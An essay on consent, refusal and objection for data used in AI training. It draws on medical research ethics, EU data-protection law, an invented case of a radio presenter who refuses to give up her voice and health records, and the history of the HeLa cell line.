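# Consent and refusal in AI training: what a person's no covers, from raw data to model weights, inferences and imitations

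## Consent, refusal, objection and withdrawal

Consent in AI training concerns when a developer may use a person's material, such as recordings of her voice or a copy of her medical file, to build an AI model. Most of the thinking about consent comes from medicine, where the working rule is that the doctor or researcher asks first and accepts a refusal. A surgeon has no other way of operating on a patient who refuses, but a developer can often get much of the same value from a copy that somebody else holds, the person's relatives, a speaker who sounds like her, or a model trained on her data years ago. How much of this her no rules out is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what kind of no it was.

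*Consent* is a competent, informed and voluntary permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A *refusal* is a person's expressed decision not to permit a use. An *objection* is a person's demand to stop a use that somebody began on a legal ground other than consent. *Withdrawal* is taking back consent given earlier.

Suppose a hospital writes to its patients about sharing their scans with a software company. A woman who signs the form consents, and if she later changes her mind, she can withdraw. Her neighbour ticks "no" and refuses. Suppose instead he had learned that the hospital had already been sending out his scans for a year, on a legal ground that does not require his consent. A letter of complaint from him would then have been an objection. The many patients who never open the envelope have done none of these things.

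Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) writes that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party, a battery into a handshake, and the commercial use of someone's name and likeness into a biography. A dinner guest enters the same house a trespasser would have, but the owner has lifted the guest's duty to keep out. A refusal therefore leaves existing duties in place and creates no new ones. Where there was no duty, a refusal has no effect, just as nobody has to stay out of a public park because someone else objects. Much of the disagreement about AI training is about which duties developers had before anyone asked for consent.

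Hurd adds that consent sometimes permits an act without making it a good one. If a presenter lets a company build something shabby out of her recordings, she has no grounds to complain about the company, though other people may still think it acted badly.

Silence sometimes expresses consent. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient does not protest, the patient has tacitly agreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, because a convention known to both of them gives the silence that meaning. "Presumed consent" is more doubtful. Under some policies, surgeons may take organs from dead people who never registered an objection, or hospitals test every incoming patient for HIV unless the patient asks them not to. Critics call this consent a fiction, since no convention tells people that their silence will count as a yes. A more charitable reading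 is that the person *would* have agreed if someone had been able to ask, but this justifies much less when the person is alive and a developer could have emailed them than when the person is an unconscious patient. Taking organs can also be defended without appeal to consent, on the grounds that the benefit to the recipient outweighs the harm to the dead. Some uses of data may be justifiable in a similar way, but the developer should then say that it is acting without consent.

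A refusal requires an act, so silence is not a refusal. Caponetto's *The Pragmatic Structure of Refusal*, a study in the philosophy of language, describes refusing permission as a reply to a request that works only if the speaker has authority over the matter. If Matt asks Clare whether he can borrow a laptop, Clare can refuse him if the laptop is hers, but if it belongs to Anna, Clare's no does not settle the matter. A refusal still counts when it is ignored. Someone who refuses to release her health information has refused, even if the other party publishes it the next day.

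On this account, a person whom nobody asked has not strictly refused. Caponetto allows a refusal to come before the question, but only if the other party was in fact about to ask. A website notice that forbids AI training fits this condition poorly, because the developer who copies the page usually did not intend to ask. The notice still counts as a refusal under the wider definition given above, which requires only that the person has expressed the decision.

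### When a yes is valid

Consent has moral and legal force only if the person is competent, informed and free. Competence means being able to understand the relevant facts, weigh them against one's own values and communicate a choice. Young children and some people with severe cognitive illness lack it, so others must decide for them. Hurd suggests that whatever would excuse a person from blame for a wrong, such as youth, insanity or duress, also invalidates that person's consent.

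Under the ethics codes, large payments, dependence on the person asking and any marked imbalance of power can make consent less than free, as threats can. A broadcaster that asks its own staff to sign over their voices has this problem even if nobody threatens them.

Information causes the most trouble in practice. Nobody can tell a patient everything, so courts and ethicists have used three standards for what to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know, given her own values, however unusual. Even after disclosure, people who join clinical trials often fail to grasp that they may receive a placebo, and they tend to overestimate what the trial will do for them. Some philosophers hold that such a person has validly consented if the researchers gave her a fair chance to understand, while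 others require that she actually understood.

A refusal has to meet much weaker conditions than consent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent adult who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Consent based on such a misunderstanding would be invalid, but medical practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force. For AI, this means that a person's refusal can be binding even if she doesn't understand how models work, while a developer who relies on her consent has to consider whether she does.

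### From Nuremberg to the biobank

After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. The trial produced a ten-point code for research, which opens with the principle that the "voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". In 1964 the World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki. Its 2013 version requires researchers to tell each potential subject about the study's aims, methods, funding, risks and benefits, and about the right to refuse or to withdraw "at any time without reprisal".

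The United States turned similar principles into regulation. The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects of 1991, known as the Common Rule, governs research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Researchers must normally obtain informed consent, and an ethics board reviews how they do so. The rule protects people whose information or samples are identifiable, so it generally does not cover work on records stripped of names. It also does not cover most work that private companies fund themselves, including the training of nearly all commercial AI models.

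All of this suited a single experiment with a known purpose. It was harder to apply to biobanks, which store blood, tissue and data for studies that nobody has yet designed. Kaye and Prictor point out in *Consent*, a chapter on health research law, that a researcher cannot disclose the aims and methods of a study that does not exist. The World Medical Association responded with the Declaration of Taipei (2002, revised in 2016), under which donors may agree to the biobank's purpose and to how it will govern its collection. Kaye and Prictor fairly describe this as agreeing that other people will decide.

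Time also complicates consent. Children whose parents enrolled them grow up and can speak for themselves, and some adults lose competence while their samples are in storage. The scope of withdrawal is also unclear. International guidelines from 2009 accept that withdrawal might mean only that the biobank collects nothing new, and leave open whether the biobank must destroy what it already has. Data, unlike a vial of blood, can also be copied without limit and sent abroad in seconds.

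AI training shares these difficulties and adds others. *From Hippocrates to AI* (2025), an essay published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the phrase "consent gap" for the difference between what a person agreed to and what a system later does with her data. The essay describes the possible uses as virtually limitless. That is too strong for many systems, such as a model that only reads chest scans, but about right for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list what customers will do with them.

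### Legal grounds other than consent

European data protection law rests only partly on consent. Consent is one of six grounds on which Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows an organisation to process personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party, so long as the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. Health data and a few other sensitive categories need a further justification under Article 9, and explicit consent is one of several.

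The legal ground a developer picks for using personal data determines how people can refuse. If it picks consent, Article 7 applies. The person may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. If it picks legitimate interests, it does not have to ask her. She then has the *Right to object* in Article 21, which is weaker in two ways. She must give grounds that relate to her particular situation, and the organisation may carry on if it can prove "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or if it needs the data for legal claims. *The right to object to processing of personal data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that organisations must tell people of this right when they first communicate with them, and must offer an online way to object if the processing happens online. That duty does little for someone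 whose words a developer copied from a public web page and who has never heard from the company.

AI developers in Europe already rely heavily on legitimate interests as a legal ground, though whether they may do so is disputed. A pending reform would settle the dispute in their favour. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus package. According to Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), a new Article 88 bis would state that developers may process personal data on this ground both to build and to operate AI. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Training sets could contain health data only as an incidental residue. A company that found some would have to delete it or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs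 and away from third parties.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues that the text assumes a company's interest prevails, even against people who were never its customers, and that mentioning Article 21 adds nothing because that article applies anyway. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing of interests, because the legal ground that the new article relies on already requires it. Cornelißen's legal argument seems stronger, but noyb's practical point stands, because a right to object is of little use to people who don't know that the processing is happening.

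The European Commission's earlier draft went further. According to an industry statement by EAIF (2026), it included a right to object that companies could not override, which would have made an objection nearly as strong as a refusal. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate.

### How a model is made and used

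What a person might be saying no to depends on how developers make and use a model, a process with four stages.

During *collection*, the first stage, the developer gathers files by copying public web pages, buying or licensing archives, or keeping what its own customers upload. It then removes duplicates and junk and converts the files into numbers. Text becomes a sequence of word fragments, and speech becomes a sequence of very short slices of sound. The developer often also computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items such as voices. Similar voices get similar lists.

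*Training* follows. A model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the model weights, and a large model has many billions of them. A training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next word. Say the true next word was "rain" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The program works out for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

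new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Next time, the model might give "rain" a probability of 0.21, for an error of 1.56. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. A speech model trains in much the same way on slices of sound, and a medical model may output the probability of a diagnosis instead of a word. Once training ends, the developer can delete every source file and the model will still run. Whatever the model learned from one person's files is in the same weights as what it learned from everyone else's.

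*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that human raters preferred or twenty hours of one person's speech. This changes the weights again, usually by less than the original training did.

Finally, people use the model. Someone sends a prompt, the computer runs it through the formula, and an answer comes out. The weights do not change at this stage, but the prompt may contain personal data, and the developer may store it for the next round of training. Some voice systems can imitate a speaker from a short clip in the prompt, even if they were never trained on that speaker's recordings. A promise not to train on someone's recordings therefore does not rule out imitating their voice.

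### Mara's refusal

An invented case makes the question concrete. Mara presents a morning programme on the radio. She comes from a family with an inherited disease. A developer is building an assistant that talks to patients in a warm, natural voice and estimates their risk of illness, and it asks Mara for her voice recordings and her health records. She understands the request and says no to both. The developer still has five routes to something like what it wanted:

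- (a) *Files held by others.* Her station keeps years of broadcasts and her hospital keeps her records. The developer can ask them instead.
- (b) *Features computed earlier.* An app that Mara once used turned her voice into an embedding, and a clinic's software gave her a risk score. The developer can buy these numbers without touching a recording or a medical file.
- (c) *Her relatives' data.* Her brother is happy to hand over his genetic test. If the disease is one where a single faulty copy of a gene is enough, and he inherited that copy, Mara's own chance of carrying it is about one in two.
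- (d) *A similar voice.* The developer hires an actor who sounds like her.
- (e) *A model already trained on her.* An older speech model had her broadcasts in its training set, and the developer builds on that.

Mara's no was a full refusal, because the developer asked her and she has authority over her own records. On some of these routes, though, she would have to do something other than refuse. If her station shares the broadcasts on the ground of legitimate interests, she can only object, with reasons, and only if she finds out. She cannot withdraw consent for the older model if she never gave it. Her brother has the right to share his own test, and both his consent and the actor's may be valid. In the actor's case, the assistant sounds like Mara even though nobody has used her data. Mara did not say whether she was refusing to hand over some files or refusing to be the voice of this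 product, and the developer did not ask which she meant.

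## How far a refusal reaches

Whether hiring the actor goes against Mara's refusal depends on what a refusal does to other people's duties. On the waiver view, a person who says no only declines to lift duties that others already had. On the new-duty view, saying no can itself give other people duties or reasons they did not have before.

### The waiver view

Most philosophers share Hurd's view that consent lifts duties. Healey (2019) distinguishes this "permissive consent" from a citizen's consent to be governed, which exposes the citizen to new duties. If consent lifts duties, refusing it leaves those duties in place.

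1. A use of someone's data wrongs her only if the user owed her a duty not to make that use.
2. Consent releases the user from the duty.
3. To refuse is to withhold the release.
4. Withholding a release leaves everyone's duties as they were.
5. So a refusal forbids only what was already forbidden.

Caponetto's analysis of refusal suggests something similar. Someone who offers money takes on a conditional obligation to pay if the other person accepts. If the other person declines, that obligation lapses. On this account, the function of refusal is to stop an obligation from arising.

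The effect of Mara's refusal depends on what each party already owed her. Her hospital had a duty of confidentiality before the developer wrote to her, and it still has one. If her contract gave the station full rights in the broadcasts, she had no claim over them to waive, so her refusal doesn't restrict the station. Nor does it bar anyone from hiring an actor, because nobody owed her a duty not to.

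Oddly, this leaves Mara where she would have been if the developer had never asked. A defender can answer that her no still changes what the developer may reasonably believe. Before she replied, it might have guessed in good faith that a presenter from a family with an inherited disease would be glad to help, but afterwards it can't. A no can also end an unspoken permission. A shop's open door lets anyone in, but a customer has to leave when the owner tells him to, because withdrawing the invitation restores the ordinary duty to keep off other people's property.

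### The new-duty view

Here the argument starts from what people can do by speaking.

1. When a matter is a person's to decide, she can give others duties or reasons by announcing her decision.
2. What becomes of her voice or her medical history is, at least in part, hers to decide, even where no existing rule covers the particular use.
3. A refusal announces her decision.
4. So a refusal gives others a duty, or at least a reason, not to bring about what she decided against, even by means that nobody had forbidden.

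The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Besides Clare and her laptop, Caponetto's examples of authority include a parent whose son wants to sleep at a friend's house. The two cases seem to work differently, though Caponetto does not say so. Clare's no leaves Matt with a duty he already had, while the parent's no can create a new one, since without a rule about sleepovers the son was free to go until the parent spoke. If Mara's authority over her voice were like the parent's, her no could rule out the actor. But a parent has authority over the child, and Mara has none over the actor or the developer.

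A better case for the new-duty view starts from the request. By asking Mara to be the voice of its assistant, the developer treated the decision as hers. If it meant to get that voice whatever she said, the request was a sham. This explains why getting the voice another way after she refused seems worse than doing so without ever having thought of her. But the argument also implies that a rival company that hired the same actor without asking Mara would have done nothing wrong, so developers would learn not to ask. Avoiding that result would require a separate duty to ask, which her refusal cannot create.

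Mara's no may also give the developer only a reason, not a new duty. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, distinguishes expressing a preference from intending to reimpose a duty. A host who yawns and remarks that it's getting late wants the guests to go, but guests who stay are rude and hardly trespassing. Mara's no may bear on the actor in the same way. The developer would then have a reason to look for a different voice, and ignoring it would be shabby but wouldn't violate any right of hers. To get from the reason to a duty, defenders of the new-duty view have to show that Mara already had some authority, so they need an account of the claims people have over their data, as the waiver view does.

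### Refusal as a political act

Some writers on refusal would object that both views take for granted who decides which claims people have. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) writes about Kahnawake, her own Mohawk community in Quebec. Under Canada's Indian Act, an Indian woman who married a white man lost her legal status, while a white woman who married an Indian man gained it. An amendment in 1985 restored the women to the federal register and left each community to decide its own membership, which divided Kahnawake bitterly. One man Simpson interviewed, whose mother had lost her status and later regained it, kept telling her that "no one seems to know" about this. Everybody knew, including Simpson, so she understood him to be declining to say more, and she left the details out of her article too.

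Simpson treats such refusals as exercises of sovereignty. People in Kahnawake also refuse the authority of border guards and of the Canadian state. In doing so, they assert a right, which the state has not fully granted, to govern themselves and how outsiders describe them. The waiver view explains these refusals poorly because it starts from existing duties, while the people refusing dispute who gets to set those duties.

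Tuck and Yang (2014), in *R-Words*, build on Simpson's article and call refusal "generative", by which they mean that it turns attention to something else. Their example is the artist Ken Gonzales-Day, who took photographs of lynchings in California, of a kind that photographers once sold as postcards, and removed the victims and the ropes. What remains is the crowd. They also object to consent forms as the main safeguard in research, since an ethics board asks each participant separately and a study can still humiliate a whole community whose members all signed. (What a group may claim about data on its members is a further question.)

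The *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, which Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) drafted after a workshop at the University of Michigan, pairs each of ten refusals about data with a commitment. In one pair, it rejects the perpetual use of data about people and commits to retiring datasets that no longer serve the people in them. In another, it commits to making "no" a real option online, and acknowledges that not everyone can refuse without suffering for it.

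*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reaches a similar position through interviews with twelve AI researchers, developers, activists and data workers. It ranks three conditions for taking part in AI properly: being informed, then consenting, then having some power over the result. A person who can only accept or decline has reached only the second. The paper mentions the moderators who made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. Whatever effect the protest had came from making the deals more costly, and it did not depend on a legal claim over each post.

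These accounts seem right about what people are doing when they refuse, and they show that refusing is more than withholding a signature. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular developer has wronged a particular person. Mara can't point to a long history of self-government and state interference with it, as Kahnawake can, so her claims need some other support.

### Four grounds for a claim over one's data

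*Property* is the simplest ground. If Mara owns her recordings, using them without permission is like borrowing Clare's laptop without asking. But it is hard to decide who owns what. Simpson quotes the philosopher John Locke, for whom a thing becomes someone's property when that person's labour removes it from its natural state, and she complains that only labour visible to certain observers ever counted. European accounts of Australia as land without owners depended on this failure to recognise labour, and the country's High Court rejected the doctrine only in 1992. Mara's claim is also weak under Locke's test, because she did the talking but engineers made the recording and the app's software computed the embedding. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, reports an argument that no patient has an exclusive right to her medical records, because taxpayers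 and insurance contributors largely pay for them.

*Privacy* does not require ownership. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that every social setting has norms about how information should move. The norms depend on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. A transfer that breaks them violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Mara tells her doctor about her brother's illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist. If the hospital sends the doctor's note to a software company, the recipient and the terms have changed. Under the theory, a new flow can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. That flexibility makes the theory hard to apply to training on broadcasts. Listeners have always been free to hear Mara, record her and do impressions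 of her, and nobody has settled whether copying ten years of programmes to build a synthetic voice fits with those customs.

A third ground is *control over how one is represented*. Simpson stopped her interviews when publishing more would have damaged the picture of themselves that Mohawk scholars had won over a century. An individual has a smaller version of this interest. Mara can reasonably object if a machine tells patients things in what they take to be her voice, whether or not the developer used her recordings. But the claim cannot extend to everything that resembles or describes her, because that would stop biographers, satirists and actors with similarly warm, low voices from doing their work.

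Lastly, Mara may want *not to serve a project she rejects*. If she thinks patients should talk to nurses, using her recordings would enlist her in something she opposes, even if no listener recognised her and no private fact got out. Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer (2009), in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, come close to accepting this reason for refusing. They argue that people ought to take part in medical research, but accept that a sincere religious belief about bodily integrity can override the obligation.

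People often describe this last ground as a fear of complicity, which is slightly wrong. A person is complicit in what she knowingly helps with, and if the developer took Mara's recordings against her will, she bears no blame for the result. Her complaint is that somebody conscripted her. Complicity is a problem for those who still have a choice, such as a clinic that considers buying the finished assistant, or a company that considers building on it. The argument against them runs:

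1. It is wrong knowingly to contribute to a wrong or to encourage more of the same.
2. Using Mara's data in breach of a valid claim wrongs her.
3. A buyer who knows this and pays anyway rewards the seller, and encourages the next taking.
4. So the buyer acts wrongly too, although the buyer took nothing.

The third step fails in some cases. If the company that took the data closed years ago and the model is free to download, using the model rewards no one. Some people would still object, as some object to vaccines developed with fetal cell lines, but they would have to say that using a product amounts to approving of its origin, and a person can use something while condemning how it was made. The second step matters just as much, because the argument only carries an existing claim from one company to the next along a supply chain. If Mara had no claim to begin with, the argument can't create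 one.

For the five routes open to the developer, the grounds give different results:

| Route | Property | Privacy | Representation | Rejected project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Files held by others | Forbids it only if Mara owns the files | Forbids taking the medical file; arguable for broadcasts | Forbids it if the product speaks as her | Forbids it |
| (b) Features computed earlier | Doubtful, since others did the computing | Forbids buying the risk score; probably the embedding too | Forbids using the embedding to reproduce her voice | Forbids it |
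| (c) Her brother's test | Allows it | Allows him to share it; forbids using it to work out Mara's risk | Forbids describing Mara as a carrier | Allows it |
| (d) A similar voice | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it if listeners would take the voice for hers | Allows it, since nothing of hers goes in |
| (e) A model already trained on her | Doubtful | Forbids it if the model can disclose facts about her | Forbids it if the model can imitate her | Forbids it, though her share may be tiny |

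Mara's reason for refusing therefore matters as much as the refusal itself, and the developer doesn't know what it is. If she objects to the product, she can complain about the old speech model but has little reason to complain about the actor. If she dislikes the thought of patients mistaking a machine for her, the actor may be the worst of the five.

### Reading an unclear no

Philosophers have asked the equivalent question about the scope of consent, meaning the range of acts it permits. One possible answer is that the person's intention determines the scope. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude, which a person can have without telling anyone. A natural addition to their view is that this attitude also determines the scope.

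Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that evidence sets the limits of consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of inviting a friend to stay at a summer house and telling the friend to bring the dog. Woodard is picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The friend may surely bring it, even if Woodard privately wanted no Labradors, because what people say publicly counts for more than what they had in mind. Under Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle, an act falls within a person's consent if she has given consent and not revoked it, and if two bodies of evidence each sufficiently support reading her as intending to cover the act. These are the reliable evidence already available and the evidence the other party would have after making the enquiries he ought to make. How much he must enquire depends on how serious a mistake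 would be.

The Due Diligence Principle replaces a view Dougherty defended in 2013, that a hidden objection could be enough to make sex nonconsensual. The two views would also differ on voice licensing. Suppose an actor licenses his voice for "customer assistants" without saying that he would never have agreed to one that chases debts. If hidden objections count, the debt-collecting assistant is outside his consent. Under the Due Diligence Principle, the answer depends on what the contract and the circumstances suggest, and on what the company would have learned by asking.

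Ichikawa thinks the principle confuses whether someone consented with whether the other person had good evidence of it. If a neighbour asks to use your garden while you are away and a passing train drowns out your yes, Dougherty has to say that your consent does not cover the visit, since the neighbour's evidence is too poor. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that you did consent and that the neighbour ought to check. A neighbour who doesn't check is careless with your rights but does not violate them. The principle also implies that a doctor can make it true that a patient consented by looking into the patient's manner of speaking, though the patient has done nothing in the meantime. Woodard adds that the principle gives poor guidance, because the parties to a dispute will disagree about which evidence was reasonable. A company with millions of contributors also could not weigh each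 one's habits and history.

Ichikawa's separation seems better suited to refusals. It distinguishes what Mara refused from how sure the developer must be before it acts.

Dougherty and Ichikawa both think a developer should hold back when consent is unclear, but it doesn't follow that the developer should read an unclear refusal broadly. Where Mara has a claim, as with her medical file, it hardly matters how broadly her refusal is read, because the developer needs her consent and doesn't have it. It matters where her claim is doubtful or missing, and there a broad reading leaves other people worse off. The actor loses a job, and Mara's brother may lose the chance to help with research into his own disease. A broad reading can also get Mara's wishes wrong, since she might be delighted for her hospital to study her records.

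There are still two reasons to lean towards the wide reading. The developer wrote the question, and courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Reading the no too narrowly is also harder to correct, because the developer may have trained a model by the time anyone complains, whereas an email can fix a reading that was too wide. So when the person who refused is easy to reach, the developer should treat an unclear no as a wide one until it has asked her what she meant.

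It cannot do that with the owners of a billion web pages. One of Caponetto's examples helps a little. James, an intern whose boss asks him for coffee every morning, says "No" one day before she asks. This counts as a refusal because her request has become routine. Now that AI companies routinely copy the web, a notice forbidding AI training looks more like James's no than it would have ten years ago. The routine also suggests that the notice covers bulk copying for training. It is a much weaker guide to whether the notice covers a historian who quotes the page, or an actor.

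### A veto over common knowledge

If a refusal covered everything derived from a person's data, each person could veto what everyone else knows. A clinic may have worked out its risk formula from 50,000 records, including Mara's, and her doctor has learned from treating her. Nobody thinks the doctor must forget what they learned. Such a veto could also block a study that nearly everyone supports. If each of 10,000 patients is independently 99.9 per cent likely to agree, and a single refusal is enough to stop the study, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

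Simpson acknowledges that when the people who generate information control access to it, this can look like "a violation of shared standards of justice and truth". She replies that colonial governments wanted knowledge of Indigenous peoples in order to rule them, and that the supposedly shared standard of open access developed to serve those governments. Tuck and Yang add that universities already limit what counts as knowledge while presenting their own knowledge as universal, and that there is some knowledge universities don't deserve. These replies are powerful where a community has had that history with researchers, but much weaker for a radio presenter whose broadcasts anyone could hear.

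Another reply is that the knowledge may not be a shared resource. Schaefer and colleagues, who think people should contribute to research, use the economist's definition of a public good: one person's use doesn't diminish another's, and keeping people out is impractical. Published medical findings meet this definition, but the weights of a commercial assistant that only its owner can run do not, because the owner can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. A company that keeps its model private is therefore in a weak position to complain that Mara is closing off a shared resource. Models whose weights anyone can download are a harder case.

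The objection also works only against a refusal without limits. Claims based on property, privacy and representation all have limits, usually at the point where nobody can learn anything about Mara from the product or mistake it for her. A claim based on the wish not to serve a project one rejects could extend indefinitely, since even a tiny contribution is a contribution. That claim should weaken as the contribution shrinks. If a developer fine-tunes an assistant on twenty hours of Mara's speech, the product depends on her and her objection is strong. If her programmes made up a millionth of an older model's training data, she has a complaint about the copying, but hardly a right to decide what happens to the model.

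### Is there a duty to contribute?

Some philosophers go further and say that people like Mara ought to have said yes. Schaefer and colleagues reject two common arguments for this. They say a general duty to do good would demand far too much and would not single out medical research. They also say that a person who declines is not free-riding in the ordinary sense. Someone who won't help pay for a speed hump on their street leaves the neighbours to pay more, but joining a trial today does not reduce the burden on past volunteers. They argue instead that medical knowledge is a public good from which everyone benefits, so everyone should do a fair share towards producing it, much as a driver should replace a worn-out catalytic converter. To show the need for more volunteers, they cite an estimate that if 10 per cent of cancer patients joined trials instead of 5, a typical study would take about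 one year instead of four.

Yet they don't remove the need for consent. Samantha has often borrowed Robert's tools, so she ought to lend him hers, but he still may not take them without her permission. On this argument, Mara might be wrong to refuse, but her refusal would still bind everyone.

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, would drop the consent requirement for some research on existing health records. They start from the duty of easy rescue, which says that people ought to help others when the benefit is great and the burden on themselves is small. They argue that research on stored records burdens patients very little. They put the yearly risk of a privacy breach in the United States at about 0.02 per cent, and refusing hardly lowers it because hospitals hold the records anyway. Refusals damage the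 research, though, because people who agree differ from people who don't. A review of 17 studies found differences in age, sex, race, education, income and health, with no consistent pattern that statisticians could correct for. In Hamburg, registrations of cancer cases fell by 70 per cent after the registry had to seek consent, and research using the registry stopped.

Ploug (2020) replies in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that this is not a duty of rescue. Rescue prevents harm, but the principle as its proponents state it covers any benefit that is easy to provide. It would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in a pond. If the duty is to prevent harm, research on records is an uncertain way of doing so, since many studies find nothing or never reach patients, and a person could give blood or money instead. Ploug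 concludes that the duty is imperfect, meaning that people should help but may choose how. The harms also go beyond stolen files. In the studies Ploug cites, 12 to 15 per cent of patients already withhold information from their doctors because they worry about privacy, which leads to worse treatment and worse records for researchers.

Müller applies the argument to medical AI. A duty of rescue falls on the person at the scene who is best placed to help, but someone who shares her records does so long before any emergency and never meets the patient. A health service may well have a duty to develop good tools, but citizens could support that work through their taxes. The average risk of a breach is low, but some people may bear more of it than others. Researchers have shown that an algorithm can match anonymised chest X-rays from a public collection to named X-rays of the same patients elsewhere,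 so the risk from a dataset can grow after people have agreed to share it. If the duty to share is meant to fill gaps in the data, it falls hardest on the groups who are missing, and biased systems have often served those groups worst.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues are right that refusals distort research, though statisticians disagree about how badly. That is a reason to improve how people are asked, and perhaps to override refusals in a few low-risk public studies that would otherwise produce wrong results. It does little to justify overriding Mara's refusal. The developer wants her medical file for its own product, so it is not the kind of research institution they had in mind, and nobody's rescue depends on using her voice.

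## Cell lines grown from donors who did not agree

A *cell line* is a population of cells, all descended from one sample, that laboratories keep growing outside the body. Like a trained model, it remains useful after the original material is gone. Some of the most widely used lines come from people who never consented, so judges, regulators and theologians have had to decide what that means for everyone who uses the cells later.

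Most cells die soon after they leave the body or stop dividing after a few dozen rounds, but some cancer cells keep dividing for as long as a technician feeds them and moves them to fresh dishes. HeLa cells, the oldest human line of this kind, double about once a day, so one cell would have about a billion descendants after thirty days. A laboratory can freeze some, mail others to colleagues and sell the rest, and every recipient can do the same. Nobody has a full list of who holds them. From the 1960s on, geneticists found that HeLa had also spread by accident, contaminating and overgrowing many cultures that laboratories believed were something else.

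### Henrietta Lacks

In January 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital diagnosed Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, with cervical cancer. On 5 February a surgeon cut two pieces of tissue from her cervix without her knowledge and passed them to George Gey, the hospital's head of tissue research, who wanted to grow a human cell line that would not die out. Lacks died on 4 October, aged 31, but her cells kept dividing. Gey gave them free to scientists around the world and said that they came from a woman called Helen Lane. Researchers have since used them in work on the polio vaccine, in vitro fertilisation and much else. *Data Hazards*, an ethics toolkit for neuroscientists, puts the number of publications involving the cells at more than 110,000.

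Accounts of the operation differ. Her estate alleges that the cutting had no medical purpose and was part of a plan to collect samples from Black women in segregated wards (*Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024). *Lessons from HeLa Cells* (Beskow, 2016) describes tissue that doctors took during diagnosis and treatment and then shared without asking, as was common at the time. The difference matters because cutting into a patient for research without telling her is an assault on almost any view, while passing on what remained after a biopsy is a lesser wrong, and American rules still allow something close to it.

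In 2013 a team posted the whole genome of one HeLa strain online. They broke no law or rule, Beskow notes, and many funders and journals require such sharing. But Rebecca Skloot's bestselling book had made Lacks's name famous three years earlier, and Lacks's genome carries information about her descendants. The researchers withdrew access to the data after the family told Skloot of its concerns, according to *HeLa Cell Sequela* (2013), an editorial in the journal that published the team's paper. *Nature* had meanwhile accepted a second HeLa genome paper, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose reviewers had not raised privacy either, according to *Post-identifiability in changing sociotechnological genomic data environments*.

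NIH officials, including the director, Francis Collins, met the family three times. A granddaughter told the *New York Times* that the main worry was what the sequence would disclose about Lacks's children and grandchildren (Zimmer 2013). In August the two sides agreed that the data from both papers would go into a controlled database. Under NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013), a researcher must describe the project and any product or patent it might lead to, and a working group that includes two family members reviews the application. Access lasts a year, after which the researcher must renew it or destroy the copies. Users may not contact the family, and they must protect data computed from the genome as carefully as the genome itself, apart from the summary results that scientists normally publish.

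The family gained influence over one copy of the genome data, though NIH's director still makes the final decision on each application. Restricting access to that copy works poorly because the cells remained on sale and thousands of freezers hold them. NIH conceded in the agreement that anyone could sequence the line again at any time, and that other public data would let someone rebuild large parts of the genome. It could only discourage this and ask funders and publishers to help.

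### The estate's lawsuits

The estate then sued companies that profit from the cells, starting with the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021. WBUR (2023) reported a settlement on 1 August 2023. Days later the estate sued Ultragenyx, a drug company that uses HeLa cells to make the viruses that carry genes into patients in gene therapy. In 2024 it sued Novartis and Viatris. Novartis settled in February 2026 and Viatris in March. All three settlements are confidential. Brittain (2026) reported that the Ultragenyx case was still going on in March 2026.

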